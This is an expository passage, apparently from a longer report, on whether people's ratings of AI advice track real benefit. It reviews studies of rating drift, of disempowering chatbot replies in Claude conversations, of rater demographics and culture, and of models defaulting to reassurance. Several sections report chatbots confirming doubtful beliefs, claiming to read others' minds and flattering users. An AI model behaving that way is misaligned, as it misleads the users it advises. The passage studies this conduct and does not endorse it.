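How far this applies to Nora depends on why the participants missed the difference. If they missed it because they didn't know what a cyclical stock is, Nora has an advantage, since she knows her brother better than any adviser does. She also cares about the outcome, whereas the participants were guessing what a fictional investor would want. But they may also have liked hearing good news, or failed to notice drawbacks the adviser had left out, and Nora could do the same. For example, she may not notice that a cheerful reply leaves out how her mother will feel about an empty chair.

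### How ratings change over several days

Most studies of advice collect one rating after one conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, collected ratings from 992 people after each of five daily conversations about their relationships. Topics included how a past hurt had affected the participant's approach to forgiveness and how to plan a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them from a long survey, or one with no personal information.

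Participants came to like the advice more whichever chatbot they used. With the ordinary chatbot, ratings of usefulness and competence each rose by about 0.14 points per session and closeness by 0.15, or more than half a point by the fifth day. Participants also reported being more inclined to take its advice. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose no faster with the personalized chatbots.

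Yet participants' ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed flat, which suggests that usefulness ratings didn't rise simply because people grew fonder of the chatbot overall. Participants may have learned to ask better questions. If everyone discussed the topics in the order the paper lists them, the later, more practical ones may also have suited a chatbot better than the first, which was to describe an ideal relationship. A rating after one conversation may therefore understate how useful people will find an adviser after a week, though we can't tell whether the advice was doing participants more good by then.

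After the first session, participants were less inclined to take advice from the personalized chatbots than from the ordinary one, by 0.34 points for the chatbot with memory and 0.39 for the one with a survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot they have just started using seems to know them. That can't explain the result for the chatbot with memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. They also note that the two personalized chatbots shared instructions that the ordinary one lacked, and these may have put people off. The gaps narrowed over the week, and the one for the chatbot with the survey profile roughly halved.

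The researchers tested over-reliance only once, after the last session, so they can't show whether it grew. Participants thought of unusual uses for a household object while the chatbot made suggestions, some of them impossible. Those who had used the personalized chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Participants accepted more of the plausible suggestions from the chatbot with memory, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of comparisons. The groups also did not differ significantly in their regret about what they had shared or decided, or in their confidence in their own abilities.

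Participants who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice at the end of the week than at the start. Those who used the one with the survey profile did not show this drop. If the drop is real, high ratings for a chatbot could accompany a harm that ratings of its replies don't measure, such as Nora no longer phoning the friend who knows her brother. But every participant talked with a chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened without one.

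The study did not follow the relationships, so it does not show whether people had the difficult conversation they had planned or whether it went well.

### Ratings of conversations that may mislead users

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in real conversations instead of running an experiment. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

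They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these things to happen:

- Reality distortion potential, as when the chatbot confirms a doubtful belief or claims to know what another person is thinking.
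- Value judgment distortion potential, as when the user relies on the chatbot to decide who is right or what kind of person someone is.
- Action distortion potential, as when the user hands over a personal decision or sends messages that the chatbot wrote.

If Nora described the quarrel and Claude told her that her brother was a narcissist, the conversation might well count as having potential for disempowerment, whether or not the description fit him. That potential is not the same as harm. The researchers compare it with a visit to a doctor, who has power over what patients believe about their health but may use it well.

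Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the overall average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it does not arise simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

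The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become actual. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief from Claude still had an above-average share of thumbs up. Users who don't realize that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to mark it down. In the December sample, most people in this position continued to believe what they had been told, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it.

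Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, such as a user who had sent a message drafted by Claude and said "it wasn't me". They probably would not have counted someone who sent such a message and was pleased with the result. The low ratings therefore don't establish that people stop liking such advice once they act on it. They do show that a rating can reflect an outcome if the user knows how things turned out and returns to the same conversation to say so.

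The higher ratings in flagged conversations don't establish that users prefer disempowering replies. Nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. People looking for validation may be generous raters who would also have liked a more careful answer. The classification is also rough. The model's labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, and a one-level error can move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate", which puts it in the flagged group. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

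They then ran a test that did compare alternative replies, using a preference model in place of users. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the reply it rated highest from larger and larger sets. If the model tended to rate disempowering replies higher, their share of the picks would have risen as the sets grew, but it changed little.

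The preference model therefore barely favored either more or less disempowering replies, although less disempowering ones were usually available. That is better than the thumbs data would suggest, perhaps because its developers had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But training with it wouldn't reliably make disempowering replies less common. The grader that sorted the replies also sometimes classified the same advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase like "but you know best".

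### Designing a more direct test

None of these studies randomly gave people differently rated advice about a real decision and then checked how that decision turned out. Researchers could recruit people who, like Nora, must make a choice within a few weeks, and randomly assign them a reassuring or a challenging adviser. Each recipient would rate the advice the same evening, and outside raters could vote on it without knowing what happened next. Comparing both sets of ratings with how the decisions turned out would show whether recipients or outside raters were better at picking the adviser that helped more.

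Researchers should measure outcomes specific to the decision. Before getting any advice, Nora could say what she wants to be true in a year, such as being on good terms with her brother or no longer dreading family events. She might later change her mind about what matters, and if she stayed home, she might persuade herself that she had been right to. Researchers should therefore also record plain facts, such as whether she and her brother are talking every Sunday again. They could ask the brother too, since advice that helps Nora might hurt him.

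A single experiment comparing two advisers would show only whether the higher-rated one did more good in that case. Researchers would need many such comparisons to learn how often the higher-rated adviser does more good. If that happened in 14 of 20 comparisons, it would be only modest evidence that ratings predict benefit, because chance alone would produce 14 or more about 6% of the time.

With 1,570 people per group, 20 separate comparisons would take 62,800 participants, about 27 times as many as the UK trial. Researchers could reduce that number by also measuring how people are doing beforehand. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier score cuts the required number by 64%, to about 22,600. Researchers can also test several features of advice on the same people, as the UK trial did by varying three at once. Each feature divides the whole sample in half,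 so every participant counts toward all three comparisons. A trial that varied reassurance, warmth and length this way could test three of the qualities people vote for without tripling the number of participants.

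## How raters' demographics and culture change the verdict

Suppose raters from group X choose the reassuring reply to Nora 60% of the time, and raters from group Y choose it 20% of the time. In a sample that is 70% X and 30% Y, the reassuring reply gets 48% of the votes and loses. In a sample that is 80% X and 20% Y, it gets 52% and wins. The result changes only because the second sample has a larger share of raters from X, since each group's preferences are the same in both.

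The result flips when group X makes up 75% of the sample. The margin of error doesn't reflect this, because it measures how much the result would vary among samples recruited in the same way. If a recruitment site's raters are always about 80% X, a study of 10,000 of them will find that the reassuring reply wins, with a margin of error under one percentage point. A team that recruits elsewhere could find with equal precision that the same reply loses.

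### Who usually rates

Raters in studies of AI advice and support are often English-speaking online workers in the United States. *MASCOT* (2026), which tested a group of AI companions, recruited 40 US residents through Prolific for its first user study, all of whom spoke English as their first language. They read a stranger's situation and two sets of AI replies. Only two people rated each pair, which is too few to show whether groups of raters disagree. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), the 170 raters discussed their own career worries rather than a stranger's, but they were also English speakers in the US, and 75% were white.

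The group of people whose votes trained early chatbots was more varied but very small. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares its participants with those in several early datasets. The table shows three of these datasets, from Anthropic, OpenAI's work on InstructGPT (a forerunner of ChatGPT), and DeepMind's work on a chatbot called Sparrow.

| Dataset | People whose background is known | Where raters lived | With a university degree |
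|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28 | All in the US | 71% |
| OpenAI | 19 of 40 | 17% US, 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 39% elsewhere | 89% |
| DeepMind | 533 | All in the UK | 100% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 26% US, 23% UK, 51% elsewhere | 59% |

The 28 people in the Anthropic row supplied more than 80% of that dataset's feedback, and none of them was over 54. If they had rated answers to Nora's question, they would all have been too young to have seen many grown children fall out and make up.

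Researchers who want a broad sample of raters have trouble getting one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta team's attempt to hire raters who matched the users of AI in five countries. The team used a company that supplies paid raters, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Raters had to know some English even if they were judging replies in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and staff needed to check the raters' written explanations. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. After a second round of recruitment, the team could pick out a subset with roughly the right mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, but it gave up on matching education.

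Low pay also affects who takes part. PRISM paid £9 an hour through Prolific, a rate that appeals most to people with free time, a computer and no better-paid work available. Half of its participants were under 35, and 58% had never married. Their age and marital history could matter a great deal when they judge advice about leaving a husband, though they may not matter for a question about recipes.

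### Datasets that record who the rater is

PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether groups disagree. Most collections of votes don't record who cast them. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Then they held up to six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models, all from late 2023. Relationships were a common subject when participants talked about their values.

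The models' ranking depended on who was rating. Relative to their overall ranks, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the US, a small Llama model fell seven places among those from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people gave quite unstable results for the top ten models. Only 60 participants were born in Asia. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa and 19 were born in Nigeria, though no participants lived in Nigeria.

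The rankings also changed with the subject. One model did well in conversations about controversial topics and badly in ordinary ones, while another did the reverse. People chose their own topics, so two groups might rank models differently just because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by giving each type of conversation equal weight. They also found clusters of nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked, and people still differed in which answers they liked.

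To see how these differences could affect the choice of a model, Kirk and colleagues simulated panels drawn from the UK and US participants, chose each panel's highest-rated model for everybody, and checked how well other people had rated it. Panels made up only of men or only of white people tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the US, panels of 100 white people did slightly better on average for the whole population than representative panels of 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

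No panel could have picked a model that most people preferred. The most popular model in the US won about 45% of the time when participants chose among it and up to three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models, but still less than half.

Zhang and colleagues measured differences between countries with much larger samples. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population. Participants saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, which included "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short replies. One reply was what a Llama model wrote by default. The researchers had selected the other three to express different values, usually on one of two scales drawn from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

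- Traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, against secular and rational ones.
- Survival values, such as economic and physical security, against self-expression and individual autonomy.

On these scales, the average person in each of the five countries preferred something close to the balanced reply, though people within each country varied widely. The researchers suggest that the countries were similar because the requests were mundane. The scales come from questions about God, abortion and national pride, and people who disagree about those may still want the same travel tips.

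Part of the variation within countries comes from the study's design. About seven of each participant's 20 requests concerned each of the two scales, and the main analysis dropped every request where the participant picked the default reply. Americans did so 61% of the time, which leaves the average American with fewer than three choices per scale. Even if participants had no leanings and chose at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a range from 0 to 1. The similarity between countries is more reliable because averaging over thousands of people removes most of this noise.

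The countries differed more on the default reply. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Inattentive raters could account for part of the gap, since random clicking would pull the rate toward 25%. But for inattention alone to explain India's rate, 72% of the Indian choices would have to be random, assuming attentive Indians liked the default as much as Americans did. Values may explain some of the gap, because the default usually leaned toward self-expression. Translation may explain some too, because all the replies were originally in English.

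### Raters can only choose from what they are shown

Neither reply tells Nora that a sister owes it to her family to attend. A rater who believes this has to pick the closer reply, and her vote will look like support for phone calls and leaving before dinner.

Zhang and colleagues found that when 21 models answered the same requests in English, their replies leaned almost entirely toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered. When the researchers had a model write four replies to the same request, usually none of them was traditional. Asking a wider range of people to rate such a set would reveal little about how much they value tradition.

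To get more varied replies, the researchers asked one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values", instead of generating each separately. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Models trained on choices among these replies learned to favor a given set of values far better than models trained on choices among the usual, less varied replies. A language model made the choices in that experiment, so although it shows that varied replies make preferences easier to learn, it doesn't show that people would be happier with the result.

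The team then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same request. Some requests concern goals and careers. The team wrote no requests about mental or emotional health, but raters could bring up family or relationships in requests of their own.

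Raters were told to go by "your own opinion and personal preferences" and ignore what others might value. Their votes therefore show which reply each rater likes, not which one would most help someone like Nora.

In two other datasets that record raters' backgrounds, people judged what is unacceptable rather than what is better. *DICES Dataset* (2023) collects many people's judgments on whether a chatbot's reply is safe and keeps the full spread of opinion for each demographic group. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part of DICES has 173 raters from the US and India judging 990 conversations, with about 72 responses per question. The raters looked for harms that included unsafe advice. For *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found various texts. Such data could show that one group finds a reply intolerable, which an overall win rate would hide. It wouldn't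 help much with Nora's two replies, since most people would probably consider both safe and inoffensive.

In 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reported a far larger comparison, with 23,404 Prolific participants and 28 models. Its researchers recruited set groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, so they can compare, for example, Labour and Conservative voters. They recruited only in the UK and the US, so they can't compare Britons with people in countries such as Nigeria.

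### How much group membership explains

Group averages can differ a lot even when a person's group predicts little about that person. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using judgments of whether online comments were toxic. They added raters' demographics to models that learn how individual raters judge, but the predictions did not improve significantly. The ecological fallacy is to assume that what is true of women on average, for example, explains how a particular woman will judge.

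*Beyond Demographics* (2025) similarly found that training a language model on raters' gender, age, race and education did little to help it predict their judgments, while training it on their earlier ratings helped by a fairly large margin.

Country accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether participants chose the default reply, but that is enough to reverse the majority. The default won a majority of choices in the US, Italy and France, but only a minority in Brazil and India. If we knew nothing about a participant and guessed that she didn't pick the default for a given request, we would be right 51% of the time. If we knew her country and guessed whichever choice was more common there, we would be right 57% of the time.

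The difference comes from averaging. One person's choice depends on her mood, her history, the wording of the reply and many other things, which together matter far more than her country. Across 3,000 people, most of those influences cancel out, and the small effect of the country they share remains. Country can therefore help a researcher predict which reply will win in India, but it isn't a reliable guide for an adviser who wants to know what Nora would prefer.

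Demographics can explain little of the overall variation in ratings even when one group's ratings differ greatly from another's. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), raters judged whether tweets were sexist, and 92% of the variation came from differences between the tweets. Demographics and random error together made up the other 8%. Yet raters from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. If a rater from the comparison group had a 50% chance of doing so, an African rater would have had about a 6% chance.

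The 92% is high because some tweets are blatantly sexist and others harmless, and nearly everyone can tell them apart. It doesn't show how people divide over a borderline tweet. With a single pair of replies, such as Nora's, there are no differences between items, so all the variation comes from the raters.

These studies may also understate how much group membership affects judgments about family life. They concern toxicity and sexism, and the standard demographic categories leave out things that could matter more to Nora's raters, such as whether they have siblings or have ever cut off a relative. Recruitment also narrows the differences between groups, since an Indian and an American who both speak English, have degrees and rate text online probably have more in common than two people picked at random from their countries.

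### Cultural norms about advice

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that few studies have directly compared what people in different countries want from AI. It cites one about AI in education, in which Nigerian participants thought about the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants thought about personalization. Raters might therefore interpret "better" differently between countries as well as between individuals.

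Research on advice between people shows that cultures differ over whether to give advice at all. Tavakoli (2013) describes a comparison in which Canadians asked for less advice than Iranians but felt more pressure from advice they hadn't asked for. If Nora asks only about the wedding and a reply also tells her to phone her brother, Canadian raters might therefore mark the reply down, while Iranian raters might see the suggestion as ordinary help.

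Cultures also differ in how directly people give advice. Russian speakers tend to use more imperatives and words like "must" when giving advice, and they often feel entitled to insist because the advice benefits the listener. Translated literally into English, such advice can sound bossy. One rater could find "You must go, and call him tonight" caring and another could find it rude, even if both agree that Nora should go.

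Yulia Chentsova Dutton of Georgetown University and Erina MacGeorge of Purdue University proposed a possible explanation, which their project would test, in a grant summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants. Advice can imply that the recipient isn't competent to manage alone, which may hurt most where people prize independence. It can also threaten "face", or social standing, which matters in much of East Asia. Advice may be more welcome in cultures where people expect to solve practical problems together, which they suggest include Russian and African American cultures.

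Raters from different cultures also agree about a lot. In *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, 227 Chinese and 248 American students read about a friend giving them advice. Both groups found the advice more effective when the friend explained why the suggested action would work and how to do it. In related research, Chinese and American participants also rated advice higher when it followed emotional support and questions about the problem, although this mattered more to the Americans. Both groups would probably favor an adviser who acknowledged Nora's hurt, asked what she had said to her brother, and then made a suggestion.

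Advice also varies with the background of the person who writes it. DeCapua and Dunham (2007) asked native and non-native speakers of American English to answer letters like those in advice columns and found important differences in how they gave advice. American columnists are therefore a local standard, and a chatbot that beats them would not necessarily beat people giving advice in another culture, such as Iran's.

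AI advice seems to reflect particular cultural values. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, compared three AI systems' advice about careers, marriage and family with World Values Survey responses from various countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values would predict. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. The individualist lean was strongest on dilemmas about gender and marriage, but it reversed on questions about authority at work.

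Advice can differ from local values without being wrong. A Nigerian woman who asks a chatbot whether she may refuse a marriage could be asking because she disagrees with her family. Values in a general survey are also a poor guide to which replies people will choose, as Zhang and colleagues found when the survey's scales failed to separate their five countries. Still, the gap suggests that if AI systems wrote both replies that raters compare, the more family-minded answer might be missing.

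### How Nora's raters could reach opposite verdicts

Suppose group X sees going to a brother's wedding as a personal choice, and group Y sees it as a duty to the whole family. Most of group X chooses the reassuring reply because it respects Nora's right to decide. Most of group Y chooses the challenging reply because it is the only one meant to get her to the ceremony.

Part of this disagreement may be about facts. Where group X lives, 60 guests come to a wedding, relatives will not mind much if one of them stays away, and a dinner next spring can repair the damage. Where group Y lives, 500 guests will notice that the sister is missing, and her mother will have to explain it for years. Each group may be right about its own surroundings. If Nora lives among people like group Y, raters from group X have misjudged how much harm staying home would do her, and their votes are poor evidence even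 if sincere.

The groups could also agree on every consequence and still differ over how much a mother's embarrassment should count against a daughter's humiliation. More information about Nora's town wouldn't settle that disagreement. If we are asking what is good for Nora, her own view of what she owes her family might settle it, but neither group has heard her view.

A sense of family duty doesn't always favor the challenging reply, either. In a family that expects siblings to respect each other, the brother broke the rules by calling Nora controlling in front of relatives, and an elder might tell her to stay away until he apologizes. Raters from such a family could also object to the challenging reply's tone, because it questions Nora's conduct when she came for support. Someone who knew only that the raters came from a "collectivist" culture could easily predict their votes wrongly.

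### Responses to disagreement between groups

A representative sample would at least keep the result from depending on who belongs to a recruitment site. If researchers can't recruit one, they can give extra weight to votes from underrepresented groups. Suppose group Y is 25% of the population but supplied only 50 of 1,000 raters. Weighting corrects the proportions, but the result is only about as precise as one from 540 raters recruited in the right proportions. Weighting also relies on those 50 people judging as the rest of group Y would, including those who don't speak English or would never sign up to rate chatbots.

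It isn't obvious which population the raters should represent in Nora's case. It could be her country, the chatbot's users, or everyone her age. Even if each group is represented in proportion to its size, a large group can outvote a small one, however strongly the small one objects.

Researchers could instead publish separate scores for each group. Readers would learn that the reassuring reply wins 60% in one group and 20% in the other, which is much more useful than the combined 52%. But smaller groups give noisier scores, and the more groups researchers compare, the more differences they will find by chance. With 22 independent groups and no real differences, there is a 68% chance that at least one will look significantly different at the usual 5% level. A developer training a single model would also still have to decide which group's score to optimize.

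A further step is to match raters to recipients. If Nora comes from a family like those in group Y, people from similar families would judge her two replies. They would know what an empty seat means and which apologies count, but they may also share her blind spots, which would make their errors more correlated than a mixed panel's. Someone from outside her culture might notice that everyone else has assumed the sister must apologize first.

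The most serious objection is that matched raters may endorse harmful norms. If a woman's husband hits her, and most people where she lives think a wife should be patient and keep the family together, matched raters might vote for the reply that tells her to go back to him. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there should be limits on what counts as legitimate feedback, since people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's. Anyone who sets such limits is overruling local raters with an outside standard, and has to defend it openly. But women in the same town who have left violent husbands also know its customs, and they might vote very differently from their neighbors.

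Asking matched raters about consequences is one way to keep the benefit of matching without letting the raters decide which advice is good. They could say how relatives would react if Nora stayed home, or whether a woman who left her husband could find somewhere to live. An adviser needs to know these things whatever its values are. People can describe a norm accurately without endorsing it, and other locals can check what they report.

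Matching also requires someone to decide which of Nora's characteristics count. She might be a Catholic, an engineer, a younger sister and the daughter of immigrants, and raters who share one of these may have little else in common with her. A chatbot that guesses her values from her nationality risks sacrificing "individual distinctiveness for cultural adaptation", as *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) puts it. The systems that Jeripity Venkata tested similarly treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys show them to be.

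Personalization avoids group labels by learning from the recipient's own choices. Research on predicting ratings supports this, because people's past judgments predict their ratings better than their demographics do. But a system needs many choices to learn from. The typical rater completed 26 conversations in Community Alignment and only six in PRISM. Nora may never have asked a chatbot about her family, and her choices about recipes and work emails won't show how much she values her brother.

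A system personalized to Nora's votes will also learn her weaknesses. If she has always preferred replies that take her side, it will give her more of them, and no other rater's votes will offset hers.

A chatbot could ask Nora about some of this, such as whether missing the wedding would shame her mother and whether she cares. Her answer would be more reliable than a guess based on her country, and it would take her a minute to give. An outside view would still be useful because her answer won't reveal what she has left out about the quarrel. But outside raters who had read her answer would at least be judging advice for Nora rather than for somebody like themselves.

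## Asking raters about long-term help instead of overall preference

Raters who know that an empty seat would shame Nora's mother might still vote for the reply they find more pleasant. One proposed fix is to ask the same raters which reply would help Nora more in the long run, instead of which is better. Researchers could also wait to ask until the consequences are clear, or ask people who give advice for a living. Changing the question is easiest, since it takes only a new line in the instructions.

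### Ranking the same replies twice

*When AI Gives Advice* tried the new question on posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with habits and self-control. For each of 50 posts, the researchers took the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They recruited 161 people on Prolific who worked as teachers, recruiters, therapists, personal trainers or in similar jobs. The researchers call these raters experts but acknowledge that "they may not technically be".

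Each rater read two posts, each with four unlabeled replies, and ranked each set of replies twice. Raters first ranked the replies by which was "the most effective overall". For the second ranking, they imagined the person following the advice for the next few months, and considered feasibility, motivation and lasting benefit.

Raters ranked both models above both Reddit comments on overall preference, and the models' lead grew when the question was about long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about level on overall preference, and GPT-4o was ahead on long-term benefit, but neither difference was statistically significant (the p-values work out to about 0.65 and 0.08). The paper's discussion still treats GPT-4o as the long-term favorite and concludes that the wording changed the order, but the data only weakly support these claims.

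The two questions are also similar. "Most effective overall" already asks about results, so a rater who took it literally might well give the same ranking twice. The long-term question asks raters both to assume that the person follows the advice and to consider whether the person would stay motivated. These instructions conflict in Nora's case, because the challenging reply might do her more good if she followed it, but she may be less likely to follow it.

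In a second experiment, 49 raters with similar jobs ranked edited replies to 25 of the posts. A language model had revised GPT-4o's replies and the top Reddit comments, either on its own or guided by changes the first group of raters had suggested.

| Reply | Place overall | Place for long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, edited by AI alone | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o reply, edited by AI alone | 2 | 1 |
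| GPT-4o reply, edited with raters' suggestions | 3 | 2 |
| Reddit comment, edited with raters' suggestions | 4 | 4 |

The winner changed with the question, but the experiment was small. If 49 people each ranked two sets of four replies at random, the gap between any two win rates would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so gaps of up to 12 points could easily arise by chance. The paper reports no significance tests for these rankings.

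Length may have mattered too. The Reddit comments averaged 113 words before editing, 317 after the AI edited them on its own, and 120 after it followed the raters' suggestions. The longer edit ranked first overall and the shorter edit ranked last, although both started from the same comments.

### How often chatbots comfort, challenge or instruct

Asking raters a better question won't help much if all the replies take the same approach. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold et al., 2026) sorts replies into five approaches, called personas, based on whether a reply soothes or challenges the person and whether it helps them see their situation realistically and make their own decision.

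| Persona | Approach | How it might answer Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | Supports her and helps her decide | "Anyone would be hurt. How do you want things to be between you in a year?" |
| Stoic | Challenges her and helps her decide | "You left out what you said to him. Phone him before you choose." |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical help | "Tell the couple by Friday so they can change the seating." |
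| Enabler | Comforts her without helping her think | "He's toxic, and you're right to stay home." |
| Doomer | Criticizes her and offers no way forward | "You two will never get along, and you're half the reason." |

The researchers collected 1,280 personal situations from Reddit, each with its top-rated comment, and had three leading models from late 2025 respond to the same situations. A language model judge labeled 46.2% of the human comments as Healer. It gave the same label to 91.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses, 95.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 99.8% of GPT-5.1's.

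People varied their approach with the situation. The share of human comments outside the Healer category was 26% on a forum about domestic violence and 93% on r/AmITheAsshole posts where readers judged the poster to be in the wrong. No model's share exceeded 26% in any of the 14 kinds of situation.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Two other judges put the models' Healer shares between 55% and 92%, against about 14% for people. All three judges found that models act as Healers more often than people do, but only the first found that models almost always do. The label covers flattery but also replies with a neutral tone that help the person think, so a reply that calmly suggested Nora phone her brother could count.

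Kumar and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, to see where the habit comes from. The Healer share rose from 26.9% after the initial training on text to 70.2% after training on example answers and 78.2% after training on preferences between replies, then fell to 74.0% in the final version.

By this judge's labels, most of the rise came before preference training, so a bias toward reassurance in the preference data can't be the main cause. Preference training accounts for a larger share by the other two judges' labels, adding 16 and 22 percentage points, compared with 23 and 19 from training on the example answers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage, partly because the earliest version needed a different prompt format.

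### Training a model to challenge people constructively

An obvious remedy is to train a model on human advice, since people challenge each other more often. Kumar and colleagues trained three versions of Olmo to imitate human replies. The results were about as varied as human advice, but much of the challenge was useless. In 199 situations where the human reply had been Stoic, 57–68% of the imitations were Doomer. In one case, a man had restricted what his wife ate because of her medical history. An imitation told him, "YTA. You need to work on your attitude." (YTA is the forum's abbreviation for "you're the asshole".)

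The researchers then asked 178 people who said they had experience giving advice to compare six replies to each of four situations. These raters ranked the replies by what the person asking for advice would most want now, and again by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting. Both rankings are predictions about the person asking, so neither shows which reply the raters themselves liked.

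Raters ranked the imitations above the ordinary version of Olmo only 23–25% of the time on what the person would want and 25–26% of the time on longer-term help. They also found the imitations less honest about risks and responsibilities, and more likely to do harm. The researchers had predicted the opposite when they registered the study. They had planned for 300 participants but got 199 complete sessions, and they removed 21 of those people for answering too fast.

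These raters saw many stern replies and ranked them low, which eases the worry that the new question's instruction to ignore comfort might lead raters to pick whichever reply sounds sternest. But they were judging a small model's imitations, so the result doesn't show how the original human replies would have ranked.

Kumar and colleagues got better results by teaching the model when to challenge people without teaching it to copy their words:

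1. For each situation, a model reconstructs a reason for the approach that the human reply took.
2. Olmo writes three replies guided by that reason and three without it.
3. A second model picks the reply whose approach is closest to the human one, and Olmo trains on the chosen replies.
4. Olmo writes new replies, and an AI judge scores them for tone, understanding, honesty, likely harm and needless length. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

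According to AI judges, the resulting model challenged people constructively in 51% of the situations that called for it and 6% of those that didn't. The imitations did so in 53–56% of the first group and 12–15% of the second. One person asked whether it was wrong to have deliberately pulled out in front of a speeding car. The ordinary version of Olmo replied that the driver had acted on what they believed was good judgment. The new model called the act reckless and pointed out the danger to both drivers.

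A different group of 159 raters compared the two versions and two others. They ranked the new model above the ordinary one 49.5% of the time when judging what the person would want now (95% interval 45.8–53.3%) and 56.3% of the time when judging what would help in the longer term (52.4–60.1%). The difference was 6.8 points (2.7–11.0). Raters therefore seem to have distinguished slightly between what people want and what would help them.

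Training could magnify this small difference. In the simplified model of training used earlier for sycophancy, with β at 3, a chatbot that starts with an even mix of the two kinds of reply ends up giving the new kind 68% of the time if raters vote on longer-term help, and just under half the time if they vote on what the person wants now.

However, raters also thought the new model's advice was more likely to leave people worse off, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. They could believe this and still expect the advice to help more, because frank advice may upset some people and do others a lot of good. Or they may have noticed a real danger. A developer who asked only about long-term help would have missed this warning, and one who relied on the AI judges, which predicted less harm, would have thought the advice had become safer.

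The second comparison was exploratory. After correction for multiple comparisons, the lower end of the interval for longer-term help is 50.9%, barely above an even split, and the interval for harm still excludes zero.

### Whether raters can predict what will help

Raters who are asked about long-term help still see only a paragraph about Nora and some replies. Neither paper followed the people who had asked for advice, so we don't know whether the replies that raters expected to help would have helped.

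Raters' predictions about long-term help can be biased toward pleasant replies, just as their votes can. Someone who believes that people do well when others support them will expect the reassuring reply to help Nora. Cheng and colleagues' participants also trusted an approving adviser's competence more, and people who think an adviser is competent will probably expect the advice to work.

The new question could still help if it made raters give less weight to agreeableness. In the simple model of ratings used earlier, where w is the weight on agreeableness and agreeable advice tends to be worse, halving w from 1 to 0.5 raises the average benefit of the top-rated reply out of ten from 0.77 to 1.33. But predicting how someone will be doing in a year is harder than saying which reply is nicer, so the answers will probably contain more random error. Random error with a standard deviation of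 about 1.2 would cancel the gain.

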